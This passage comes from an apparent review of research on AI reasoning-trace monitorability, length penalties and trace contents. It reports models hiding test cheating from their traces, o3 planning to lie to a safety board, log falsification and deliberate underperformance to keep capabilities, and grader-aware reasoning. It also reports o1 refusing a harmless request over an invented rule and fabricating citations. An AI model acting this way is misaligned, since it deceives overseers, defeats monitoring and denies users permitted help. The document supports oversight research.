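A 2026 proposal would train the trace for monitorability itself, by rewarding it for being informative about the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues worked out the theory in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), and Bakker and Anwar turned it into a separate training stage.

Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and O the output. Let H stand for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The quantity to maximise is the conditional mutual information

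I(O;Z|X) = H(O|X) − H(O|X,Z)

The information a trace carries about the output is the amount that reading it reduces uncertainty about that output for someone who has already seen the prompt. If a model is equally likely to cheat or solve a task honestly, the trace carries 1 bit about that choice when it always reveals which the model will do, and 0 bits when it is the same in both cases.

To estimate this in training, the model writes n traces and outputs for each prompt. The algorithm then checks how probable each output is after its own trace and after each of the n traces in the group. The reward for attempt i is

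rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ|x,zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ|x,zₖ))]

where π is the model's own probability and |oᵢ| is the length of the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04 after the other three. The average is 0.25, and the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If the program were equally probable after all four traces, the reward would be zero.

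Every number in the formula comes from the model being trained. Nobody has to label outputs as honest or dishonest, so the method can be used without knowing in advance what misbehaviour to look for. No monitor is involved either, so the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor would miss, but the method still puts direct pressure on the reasoning.

The formula measures how well the model's own probabilities link trace and output, so a trace that means "cheat" only to the model would score as well as one that plainly admits cheating. Bakker and Anwar therefore limit how far training can change the outputs that follow a given trace. This discourages the model from inventing a private code, although it would also tend to preserve one the model already had. They also concentrate the reward on the least informative traces, because a good average could hide a few opaque ones.

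### Repairing three degraded models

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose traces earlier training had made less useful.

One model, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, had been trained with a length penalty. Another language model rated its traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. On difficult science questions, the penalty had lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. Training the reasoning to be clear raised it to 3.66, recovering 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On AIME math problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

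In the coding case, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had learned to pass the tests it could see while keeping its cheating out of the trace. The researchers used extra tests to check which programs really worked. For the customer-support case, they trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to deny known product defects and described a monitor looking for signs of concealment. The last column below is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share the monitor missed.

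| Model | Misbehaviour | Monitor's recall | Misbehaviour missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Coding, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Customer support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Customer support, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

The results are impressive for a method that never rewards honesty. In the coding case, the monitor wrongly flagged 3.9% of non-cheating programs, up from 2.9%. Without the limit on how much the method could change what traces lead to, recall was higher (54.5%), but false alarms rose to 20.1% and the model solved fewer tasks properly.

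Most of the improvement in the coding case came from better behaviour. If recall had stayed at 1.4%, the fall in cheating alone would have cut missed cases of cheating from 85% to about 26% of attempts. The share of programs that really worked rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. When the researchers gave the new traces to the old, cheating model, it wrote working code 47.6% of the time, so it could already solve many of the tasks. Training had shifted it towards traces that led to real solutions. Bakker and Anwar call this shift "replacement", as opposed to "revelation", where the model keeps misbehaving but its traces show it.

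This is good for a developer, but it makes the method harder to evaluate, because another model might not have an honest alternative so readily available. The customer-support result also varied a good deal between runs, and even after the repair the model denied defects far more often than the original GPT-OSS-120B, which did so 0.7% of the time.

The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a small monitor read partial traces and predicted whether the response would be safe. Its accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the method can make traces longer. With the looser of two limits on changing its outputs, the original GPT-OSS-120B's median trace on the science questions grew 44%, from 881 to 1,269 tokens, while its rating rose only from 3.79 to 3.84, a gain that would rarely justify the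 extra tokens.

### Which kinds of training reward leaving things out

"Clear and presentable" covers several different rewards, some riskier than others. A useful test of a reward's risk is whether a model that plans to cheat would score better by leaving the plan out of its trace.

DeepSeek's language reward mostly passes the test. A plan to cheat scores as well as an honest plan if both are in fluent English, so the model gains nothing by leaving the plan to cheat out of its trace. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward, which also covered the trace, fails for the same reason as OpenAI's penalty on bad thoughts. DeepSeek trained the safety grader on 106,000 examples labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The exposure was fairly brief, because DeepSeek used its general and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, after finding that more could lead to reward hacking. Cleaning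 up a trace's language for display is therefore fairly safe, but cleaning up its content is risky.

Rewarding whatever a reader finds convincing is risky too. In one variant of their game, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's approval. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, while it was still learning to get the verifier's approval. Their main method avoided this because they had an answer key. No answer key exists for a model's intentions, so nothing would correct a grader that rewards traces for sounding well-intentioned.

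A reward for brevity encourages the model to drop anything the answer doesn't need, often including a confession, even though the reward doesn't target incriminating text. The fall in GPT-OSS-120B's ratings is consistent with this, as is the broader finding in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that longer traces are typically easier to monitor.

Rewarding informativeness comes out best, because a trace that would fit an honest solution equally well earns little. But information about the output need not be the information a monitor wants. Let Y be the property of interest, such as whether the code cheats. Anwar and colleagues show that

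I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)

Only the first term on the right helps the monitor. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of four programs. Two cheat and two don't, and one program in each pair uses a loop. A trace that reveals only whether the program has a loop carries 1 bit about the output, and so does a trace that reveals only whether it cheats. Both traces earn the same reward, but the one about the loop doesn't help a monitor detect cheating.

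The mathematics also assumes that Y can be determined from the prompt and output. A model's motive or its suspicion that the task is a test often can't be, so the reward gives the model no particular reason to mention them. The reward also doesn't help with perfectly consistent misbehaviour. If a model always responds to a prompt with the same cheat, its output is already certain, so a confession adds no information.

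Another risk is that a trace could become a draft of the output, which would make it highly informative but useless to a monitor that can already read the output. Anwar and colleagues have not seen this happen. They suggest that copying is not a stable strategy because the output is not fully determined while the model is still writing the trace. But in both the coding and customer-support experiments, the monitor read the trace without the output, so the gains in recall don't show how much the repaired traces would add for a monitor that already had the output.

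## How many tokens untrained reasoning wastes, and what shortening it does

Developers have the clearest financial reason to train for brevity, and some of the tokens in an untrained trace do seem wasted. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) asked a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 what 1+1 is. It wrote more than a page, going through apples, blocks, fingers, binary, Boolean algebra, the Peano axioms and Roman numerals before settling on 2. After training that favoured short solutions, the same model answered in three sentences.

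Text that the answer doesn't need may still be useful to a monitor, so its effects on accuracy and monitoring have to be measured separately. There is far more evidence on accuracy.

### Why traces run long

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that an outcome reward gives the same reward to a correct answer that took 50 tokens as to one that took 2,000. If an extra round of checking raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 81%, training favours the extra round even if it doubles the length of the trace.

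Training also can't separate the useful parts of a successful attempt from the useless ones, so rewarding a correct solution that includes a needless digression into Roman numerals reinforces the digression too.

Some common implementations of reinforcement learning can add to this without the developer intending it, because they average the training signal over all the tokens in an attempt. A wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens is then discouraged a tenth as much per token as a wrong attempt of 1,000, so training pushes less hard against long failures. Among right answers, the averaging favours short ones. When Arora and Zanette trained their model with no length penalty, its solutions to a standard set of maths problems still became about a sixth shorter. This stopped when they corrected the averaging.

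Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *When More is Less* that accuracy typically rises and then falls as the number of reasoning steps grows. Past the peak, a developer pays for extra steps that make the answers worse. The computation required also grows faster than the length of the reasoning, because a transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

Asking a model to use fewer tokens doesn't necessarily work. Arora and Zanette's model wrote an average of 3,435 tokens when told to answer in fewer than 256, and 3,815 when allowed 4,096.

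### How a length penalty works

The usual remedy is a length penalty, a term in the training score that favours shorter traces. Arora and Zanette used

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The length of the attempt comes in through

z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation of length

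where the mean and standard deviation cover only the model's correct attempts at the same question. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1, so that one freakishly long attempt can't dominate.

Suppose the correct attempts at a question average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and α is 0.2.

- A correct attempt of 3,000 tokens has z = −1 and σ(z) ≈ 0.27, so R ≈ 0.95.
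- A correct attempt of 6,000 tokens has z = 2 and σ(z) ≈ 0.88, so R ≈ 0.82.
- A wrong attempt scores 0 at any length.

Doubling α to 0.4 lowers the scores of the two correct answers to about 0.89 and 0.65. A long correct answer still scores higher than a short wrong one. The formula compares attempts only with others at the same question, so it doesn't penalize hard problems for needing long solutions.

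The penalty is easy to misapply. The advantage formula that DeepSeek used divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the two correct attempts above were the whole group, their rewards would be 0.946 and 0.824, and the formula would turn them into advantages of +1 and −1. Cutting α to a tenth, 0.02, would give the same advantages. Whenever every attempt is right, the length penalty becomes the entire training signal, however small the developer makes it. Arora and Zanette found that dividing by the standard deviation shortened responses so fast that accuracy dropped sharply, so they left the division out. Penalising length early in training can also make a model collapse into very short outputs before it has learned to solve the problems.

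A length penalty counts as direct pressure, since the score depends on the trace, but the pressure on any one sentence is small. In the example above, adding a 25-token admission of cheating to an average-length trace would raise z by 0.025 and lower the reward by about 0.001. For the same admission, OpenAI's penalty on bad thoughts took away the whole reward. A length penalty pushes a model much harder to drop three paragraphs of rechecking than to drop one incriminating sentence. If writing the plan down helps the model carry it out, keeping that sentence may raise the reward overall.

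The pressure to shorten traces is weak, but it doesn't go away. Arora and Zanette prove that, under idealised assumptions, the best possible model under their reward always gives the shortest correct solution. Such a model would write nothing just to help a monitor, and it would write no trace for a task it could do without written reasoning.

### How much length a model can lose

Arora and Zanette trained the 7-billion-parameter model for only 100 steps at each setting, then tested it on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500 (harder competition questions) and the 2024 AIME. Each cell gives the average number of tokens and the accuracy.

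| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,547; 92.0% | 4,086; 93.2% | 12,837; 56.3% |
| α = 0 (no penalty) | 1,271; 92.6% | 3,416; 92.7% | 11,800; 54.1% |
| α = 0.1 | 528; 90.3% | 2,568; 91.0% | 10,802; 53.0% |
| α = 0.2 | 263; 87.2% | 2,121; 89.1% | 9,410; 52.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 133; 83.6% | 1,678; 84.4% | 8,798; 49.9% |

More of the trace could be cut on easier problems. At α = 0.1, the model used 66% fewer tokens on GSM8K, 37% fewer on MATH500 and 16% fewer on AIME, with accuracy losses of about two to three percentage points. AIME has just 30 questions, so small differences there could easily be noise. The original model's length also varied more between attempts on easier problems. Over eight attempts at the same question, the shortest was 44% below the average length on GSM8K but only 26% below it on AIME.

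Later methods do somewhat better. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model to begin each response by choosing whether to answer at once, reason briefly or reason at length. On MATH500, this cut the average response by 41%, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. On GSM8K, responses were 76% shorter. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA returned to the simplest penalty, cutting off any response that exceeds a limit. They shortened outputs by over 70% and still achieved higher accuracy than all the earlier methods they compared. They attribute the usual loss of accuracy to poor optimisation rather than to the simplicity of the penalty. One of their fixes is to normalise rewards over a whole batch of questions, which should avoid the problem with small groups described above.

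These percentages come from small models, mostly on maths problems with known answers, so they may not carry over to frontier models.

Shortening the reasoning saves little money on a single question. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, an average MATH500 solution costs 4.1 cents from the original 7B model and 2.6 cents from the version trained at α = 0.1. Over a million questions, the penalty saves about $15,200 and produces about 22,000 more wrong answers, so the developer saves 69 cents for each additional error. With the figures from Kassenaar and colleagues, the saving is about $1.42 per additional error. Few customers would accept either trade-off on work they cared about. Waiting time may matter more to them. At 100 tokens a second, the shorter solution arrives after 26 seconds instead of 41.

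### Whether shorter traces admit less

Experiments on how shortening reasoning traces affects monitoring appear to contradict each other. Most use a hint test, in which researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its trace acknowledges the hint.

Arora and Zanette reported that length penalties made traces less faithful on such a test, based on a search of the traces for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor". In early 2026, two researchers on a short project reported the opposite. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, on maths problems with the same kind of penalty, then tested them on 5,000 questions with various hints. The stronger the penalty and the longer the training, the more often the traces mentioned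 relying on the hint.

| Experiment | Models | What counted in the trace's favour | Effect of shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | Small imitations of R1 | Mentions the hint | Worse |
| 2026 project, rescoring those models | The same | Says the answer depends on the hint | Better |
| 2026 project, new training | Qwen3-4B, Nemotron-Nano-8B | Says the answer depends on the hint | Better |
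| Bakker and Anwar | GPT-OSS-120B | Complete and clear reasoning, with no hint involved | Slightly worse |

The scoring rule seems to explain most of the disagreement between the hint tests. If a trace reads "The professor says B, but I should work this out for myself" and the model then chooses B, a keyword search counts the trace as faithful. The 2026 project had a language model judge whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer, and this trace would fail. The project closely reproduced the earlier results on all but one of the models when it used the keyword rule. Under the stricter rule, faithfulness on those models rose with the penalty.

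Both results can be true, because a shortened trace may lose passing mentions of the professor and keep the reason for the answer. The stricter rule is closer to what faithfulness means, but passing mentions are still useful. For example, any mention of a suspicious file would help a monitor detect whether the model noticed it.

Moving the hint between the beginning, middle and end of the prompt also changed the scores considerably, which makes raw percentages from different studies hard to compare. Penalty strength is a less likely explanation for the conflict, since stronger penalties brought more admissions in the 2026 project. That trend may not continue, because admissions were most common in the same range of trace lengths in every version of Qwen3-4B, and a harsher penalty could push traces below that range.

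Nobody has explained why admissions rose. The original model may already have admitted using the hint more often in short traces, and the penalty may only have made short traces more common. That could account for at most about 41% of the increase at the strongest penalty, because the penalised models admitted it more often than the original did even in traces of the same length. When asked afterwards, they were also more likely to admit using the hint, even if they were reading the original model's trace instead of their own.

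The measure has a weakness that affects both sides. It gives the share of switched answers that the trace acknowledges, not how many answers switched. Suppose a penalty raises the number of switches from 100 to 200 and the share acknowledged from 40% to 60%. The model looks more faithful, but unacknowledged switches have risen from 60 to 80.

The training tasks are a bigger limitation. Training applied the penalty to correct solutions of ordinary maths problems, which involved no hints or cheating for the model to disclose. In a coding environment where a model can cheat, successful attempts would include cheats, and the penalty would act directly on the sentences that describe them. The hint experiments don't show what would happen to those sentences.

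The 2026 project did find some behaviour that a monitor should catch. In one task, Qwen3-4B had to count the errors in a long text that contained one spelling mistake. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. The penalised model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once, a shortcut that a monitor could see in the trace. In a second task, the model had to reorganise a piece of code and return all of it, and heavily penalised versions often left out sections that needed no changes. A language model reading the traces could not detect this, because the decision never appeared in them.

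Bakker and Anwar collected ratings for GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, that measure completeness and clarity instead of hints. Their score is the geometric mean of the two, so a trace rated 4 on one and 1 on the other scores 2. On difficult science questions, more than half of the drop in score came in the first 100 of 200 training steps with the length penalty. The score fell from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME problems, but only from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. These losses are modest, and training for informativeness can undo part of them. But a judge's rating of mathematical or scientific reasoning is a distant proxy for how much misbehaviour a monitor catches.

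### Why longer traces are usually easier to monitor

OpenAI measured monitorability more directly in December 2025, using 13 evaluations across 24 environments. Some changed the model's situation and tested whether a monitor could tell from the trace why the model's behaviour had changed. Others tested whether the monitor could identify which route the model had taken to a solution, or whether its output had some property such as cheating. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Letting monitors reason for longer also helped more when they could see the trace than when they saw only actions and answers.

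This doesn't refute the 2026 project, because OpenAI varied how long models reasoned when they ran, whereas a length penalty changes the model's weights. A model that stops early because of a setting hasn't been trained in what to leave out. OpenAI does list limits on reasoning length as one way reinforcement learning could harm monitorability, since such limits reward models for reasoning less. In the two frontier training runs it examined, monitorability rose early and then changed little.

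Reasoning length also trades off against model size, and OpenAI had this tradeoff in mind when it used "monitorability tax" in its narrower sense. It trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100, then compared large models that reason briefly with smaller ones that reason for longer, matching them by capability. The comparison ignores waiting time and rests on one training run per size, and the medium-sized model was noticeably out of line with the rest.

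A developer may be able to keep routine reasoning traces short and make up for some of the lost text by asking for more reasoning only in suspicious cases. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had done "something sketchy", and let the monitor read the new reasoning. This improved monitoring most when the original reasoning effort was low. Most of the benefit came from the follow-up traces, since the models' answers were less forthcoming. These results are preliminary.

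### How much a developer could save

Some savings require no training on the trace. *Re-FORC* (2025) predicts how much further reasoning is likely to improve an answer, and stops the model when the predicted gain falls below a threshold the user sets. With Qwen3-4B it used 26% less compute than one rival method for limiting reasoning and 21% less than another, at similar accuracy. Stopping a model early leaves the monitor with less to read, but it gives the model no incentive to hide anything. A developer who wants to keep traces untrained should try early stopping first.

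If the developer does use a length penalty, the saving per run, S, has to cover any loss of recall. With b and L again standing for the rate of misbehaviour and the cost of a missed case, and leaving aside any change in accuracy or in b, shortening pays when

S > b · L · (r_long − r_short)

where r_long and r_short are the monitor's recall on long and short traces. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens of reasoning per run, and a penalty removes 30% of them. At $10 per million tokens, S is $0.60. If the agent misbehaves in 0.8% of runs and each miss costs $100, shortening pays unless recall falls by more than 75 percentage points. If each miss costs $10,000, a fall of 0.75 points is enough to cancel the saving.

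No experiment described here measured a monitor's recall on an agent's misbehaviour before and after a length penalty, so any estimate of how many tokens can safely be cut is partly guesswork. On routine questions, cutting about a third looks reasonable, because the accuracy loss is small, the evidence of harm to monitoring is mixed and a missed case usually does little harm. On very easy questions the cut could be half or more. On the hardest problems, the maths results suggest that only about 15% to 25% of the trace can be cut, even if accuracy is the only concern. Those are also the tasks where the model most needs written reasoning and the trace is most useful to a monitor, so for agents doing consequential work the tokens are probably worth paying for.

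## What raw reasoning contains and how readers take it

Raw traces can contain wrong turns, plans to deceive, private jargon and personal data, each of which gives a developer some reason to clean them up. But most of the raw traces that outsiders can read come from models whose developers had already trained the traces to some extent, so bad content in a trace isn't always the result of leaving it untrained.

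OpenAI's o1 system card, a safety document that accompanies the model, describes deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about OpenAI's safety policies before it answers (OpenAI, 2024). The later card for o3 and o4-mini lists the same method.

| Model | Known training on its traces | Status |
|---|---|---|
| o3 before safety training | Capability training only at this stage; any earlier pressure is unpublished | Probably the closest to untrained |
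| o1 and the released o3 | Deliberative alignment | Shaped |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Curated examples, a language reward and a harmlessness grader | Shaped |
| s1 and the small models based on R1 | Imitation of other models' traces | Inherited from those models |
| Qwen3, QwQ, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-3.5-Flash | Only partly public | Uncertain |

### Wrong turns and invented rules

A user asked o1 for help with a study plan for a Chinese university application. In its trace, the model recalled that institutions warn against using AI to cheat, decided that an admissions essay might count as cheating, and concluded, "It's doping." The user saw only a one-line refusal. OpenAI classes this as a hallucinated policy, meaning that the model obeyed a rule it had made up.

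Another user asked o1 to cite papers. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it must not invent references and decided to say it couldn't find any. Its answer then listed four. OpenAI searched for the first and couldn't find it.

To see how common such cases were, OpenAI had GPT-4o read 102,443 traces and answers that o1-preview, an earlier version, produced for synthetic prompts. It flagged 180 (0.17%) as deceptive. Of these, 91 involved invented policies, 43 involved information the model apparently made up knowingly, and 46 were mostly harmless. GPT-4o had judged 92% of a small validation set correctly, so it may have missed some cases.

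In both examples the mistake appeared in the answer, and a tidier trace would not have helped the user. The applicant would have been better off seeing the trace, because it showed that the refusal was based on a rule that didn't exist.

### Plans to deceive and talk of being tested

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) quotes traces from o3 before any safety training. In one test, the model answers a private survey that will decide what it may do in a later deployment. It must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if they look too power-seeking. The trace includes "they can't check. So we can lie", then mentions the risk that a hidden evaluation might compare the copy with the original.

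OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about rewards, graders or oversight that aren't part of the task's scenario. During o3's capability training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the traces stayed about the same length.

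OpenAI found no sign that the model had adopted a malicious persona, although some of these passages sound hostile. These passages are also rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled staff conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of model turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic.

Safety training had very different effects on different tests:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
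|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Underperforming on purpose to avoid losing capabilities | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row means the model stopped thinking about the graders or only stopped writing about them. A developer who trained directly against remarks about graders would also lose the text that researchers now use to check other ways of detecting this behaviour.

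OpenAI could not work out from the traces why the model took misaligned actions in these tests. It also could not always tell whether the model believed it was in training, in an evaluation or in real use.

### Private vocabulary and mixed languages

During capability training, o3 began to use the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and more often to mean whatever was overseeing or grading it. OpenAI's researchers had to read many traces by hand to notice this. The released o3 also produces strings of near-nonsense, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The earlier o1 used similar wording, including "disclaim synergy" in its trace about the missing references.

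Researchers disagree about the cause in the comments on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, an online essay. Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote OpenAI's post on metagaming, compares o3 before and after safety training, during which OpenAI trained the model to imitate example traces. Before safety training, the model's words had already drifted in meaning, but its traces had few of the long repetitive strings that became common afterward. Schoen concludes that outcome rewards make meanings drift unless a developer intervenes, and that safety training caused almost all the repetition.

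The blogger nostalgebraist agrees that the repetition probably serves no useful purpose, but doubts that drift is the normal result of outcome training. Traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and several other families are much closer to ordinary English than those of o3, even o3 before safety training, and some of these models are more capable than o3. Schoen replies that their developers may have trained the traces to be readable. Nostalgebraist objects that this makes the theory hard to test, because unreadable traces count as evidence for it while any readable trace can be attributed to such training.

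Schoen's before-and-after comparison is good evidence about the repetition, and it suggests that o3's strangest text came from training on the trace rather than from leaving it untrained. The case for drift is weaker because it relies heavily on one developer's models. Later OpenAI models may share o3's habits because they learned from its traces, in which case they aren't independent examples.

Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* gave R1-Zero an illegibility score of 4.59 and R1 a score of 4.30, according to figures that nostalgebraist quotes. On this measure, DeepSeek's readability training for R1 made little difference. QwQ, from the Qwen team, scored 3.78, and small models trained to imitate R1 scored about 3.3. Nostalgebraist is sceptical of the R1 score, having found R1's traces much easier to read than o3's.

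Some of the oddities seem too common to be just a few selected examples. One commenter notes that o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text, and that the model's odd words were more common on graduate-level science questions than in tests for scheming. In one trace that nostalgebraist describes, the model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before breaking out of the loop. A reader might take such a passage for distress, but it could equally be a fault of training, and the reader can't tell which from the text alone.

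Newer models also mix languages in their reasoning, as DeepSeek saw R1-Zero do. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, quoted in the same discussion, reports that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, so a multilingual monitor might understand them easily. They appeared more often when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

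### Dangerous detail and private data

A model can work through a harmful request in its trace and then refuse it. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that found that open reasoning models such as R1 often wrote harmful content in their traces even when their answers were safe. R1's brief harmlessness training covered its traces too and evidently did not remove the problem, so leaving traces untrained doesn't fully explain it.

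Green and colleagues studied private data in more detail. They gave models the profile of an invented user, with 26 facts such as name, age and health conditions. The model acted as the user's assistant in one of eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table, and had to decide whether to share a particular fact. They prompted it to use placeholders in its trace instead of the real data. With 20 profiles, this made 4,160 cases.

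The models mostly did not follow the instruction. R1 used placeholders most often, but in only 5.4% of its traces, and it wrote out at least one private fact in 49.5%. The share of traces with private data ranged from 19.1% for s1 to 78.0% for s1.1, a related model. The researchers examined 100 leaking traces and found that about three-quarters of the leaks were simple recall, such as writing down the user's age when asked about it.

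A private fact in a trace does harm only if the wrong person sees it, and hiding the trace doesn't fully prevent that. In one case, R1 correctly refused to give the user's age to a restaurant, but then continued reasoning in its answer and wrote "The user's age is 41". On average, models let some reasoning slip into 5.6% of their answers. The researchers also tried a simple attack, asking a model to repeat anything in its context that began with a typical opening phrase such as "Okay". In 24.7% of cases, this extracted at least one private fact that a similar attack on the prompt did not. All the models were open, and a commercial service might block such an attack.

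When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers that protected private data rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12. The extra reasoning seems to make models more cautious about what they share, but they exercise that caution by going over the data again in the trace.

Green and colleagues replaced every private fact in the finished trace with a placeholder before the model wrote its answer. The models were then 8 percentage points less likely, on average, to share facts they should have shared, while the privacy of their answers improved by only 3 points.

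Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, had more success with training. They had a model rewrite R1's reasoning traces on grade-school maths problems to follow instructions, such as reasoning in bullet points or in the voice of Jack Sparrow, then trained six small models to imitate the results. The models used one set of add-on weights for the trace and another for the answer, which kept gains in one from harming the other. None of this training concerned privacy, but the models became much better at obeying privacy instructions in their traces. On two privacy tests, the average improvement was about 22 percentage points, and the largest was 52. Some models became less useful at their tasks.

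This training doesn't penalise signs of misbehaviour, so it gives a model no direct reason to hide them. But it does make the trace easier to control, and a model that can leave a password out of its trace on request might also be able to leave out a plan. A developer using this method would want to test monitoring before and after the training.

Cleaning up the trace would achieve little if the answer revealed the same information. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* by scoring traces and answers separately on 1,000 tasks they built, in which no single source revealed a secret but several together did. In their example, an assistant preparing an expense report sees a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a search about non-compete agreements. It infers that the user may be looking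 for another job and says so in a report to the user's manager.

Four models with reasoning switched on produced 4,000 pairs of traces and answers:

| Where the secret appeared | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 2,855 | 71.4% |
| Trace only | 440 | 11.0% |
| Answer only | 402 | 10.1% |
| Neither | 303 | 7.6% |

Hiding or cleaning every trace would have fixed only the 11% of cases in the second row. The other leaks would still have reached the manager. Secrets appeared in 90.4% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's traces but only 67.7% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's. That gap may be partly because Google usually gives users summaries of its models' reasoning.

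### What people understand from a trace

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones, using traces that R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 grade-school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. They showed 80 graduates a later sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced it.

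Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. None of them scored above 50%. A background in science, experience with AI, and spending longer on a question made no significant difference. Even when at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time.

In one question, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the correct choice for the earlier sentence it depends on is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that line, the model started to plan its approach instead. A natural guess is an earlier sentence giving the distance, but deleting that sentence changed nothing, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the question.

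The example shows that the test is demanding, because people have to work out what made a model write a particular sentence. That is hard to guess when the same fact appears in several places. People who fail the test might still recognise a plan to cheat when they read one. The result therefore gives more reason to distrust readers' accounts of how a model reached its answer than to think they would miss an open confession.

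Participants did much better with R1's traces (37.8%) than with Qwen3's (20.9%). DeepSeek's work on readability might have helped, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether traces make people trust wrong answers. The participants had a high-school education, and the science and maths problems were too hard for them to check. Each person judged eight of R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw different material alongside the answers. The acceptance rates below follow from the precision and recall the paper reports.

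| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only about 2, and the smaller increase could easily be chance in groups this small. These results are more favorable to traces than the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. The trace didn't help people catch mistakes, though, and they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only the arguments for and against noticeably reduced that share. A company that wants users to notice errors would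 do better to generate a critique than to polish the trace.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports another experiment on trust. The researchers told participants that the AI advising them lacked one crucial piece of information that they had. Participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version and 81.7% when they saw a long one. Showing reasoning therefore made people defer more even though they had a good reason to defer less, and a short, tidy version had about the same effect as a long one.

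How clear reasoning is to people can also differ from how useful it is to a model. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on question-answering examples with different kinds of reasoning attached: R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and short, correct derivations generated by a program. R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of four cases. They also had 100 people rate the reasoning, with 25 seeing each kind.

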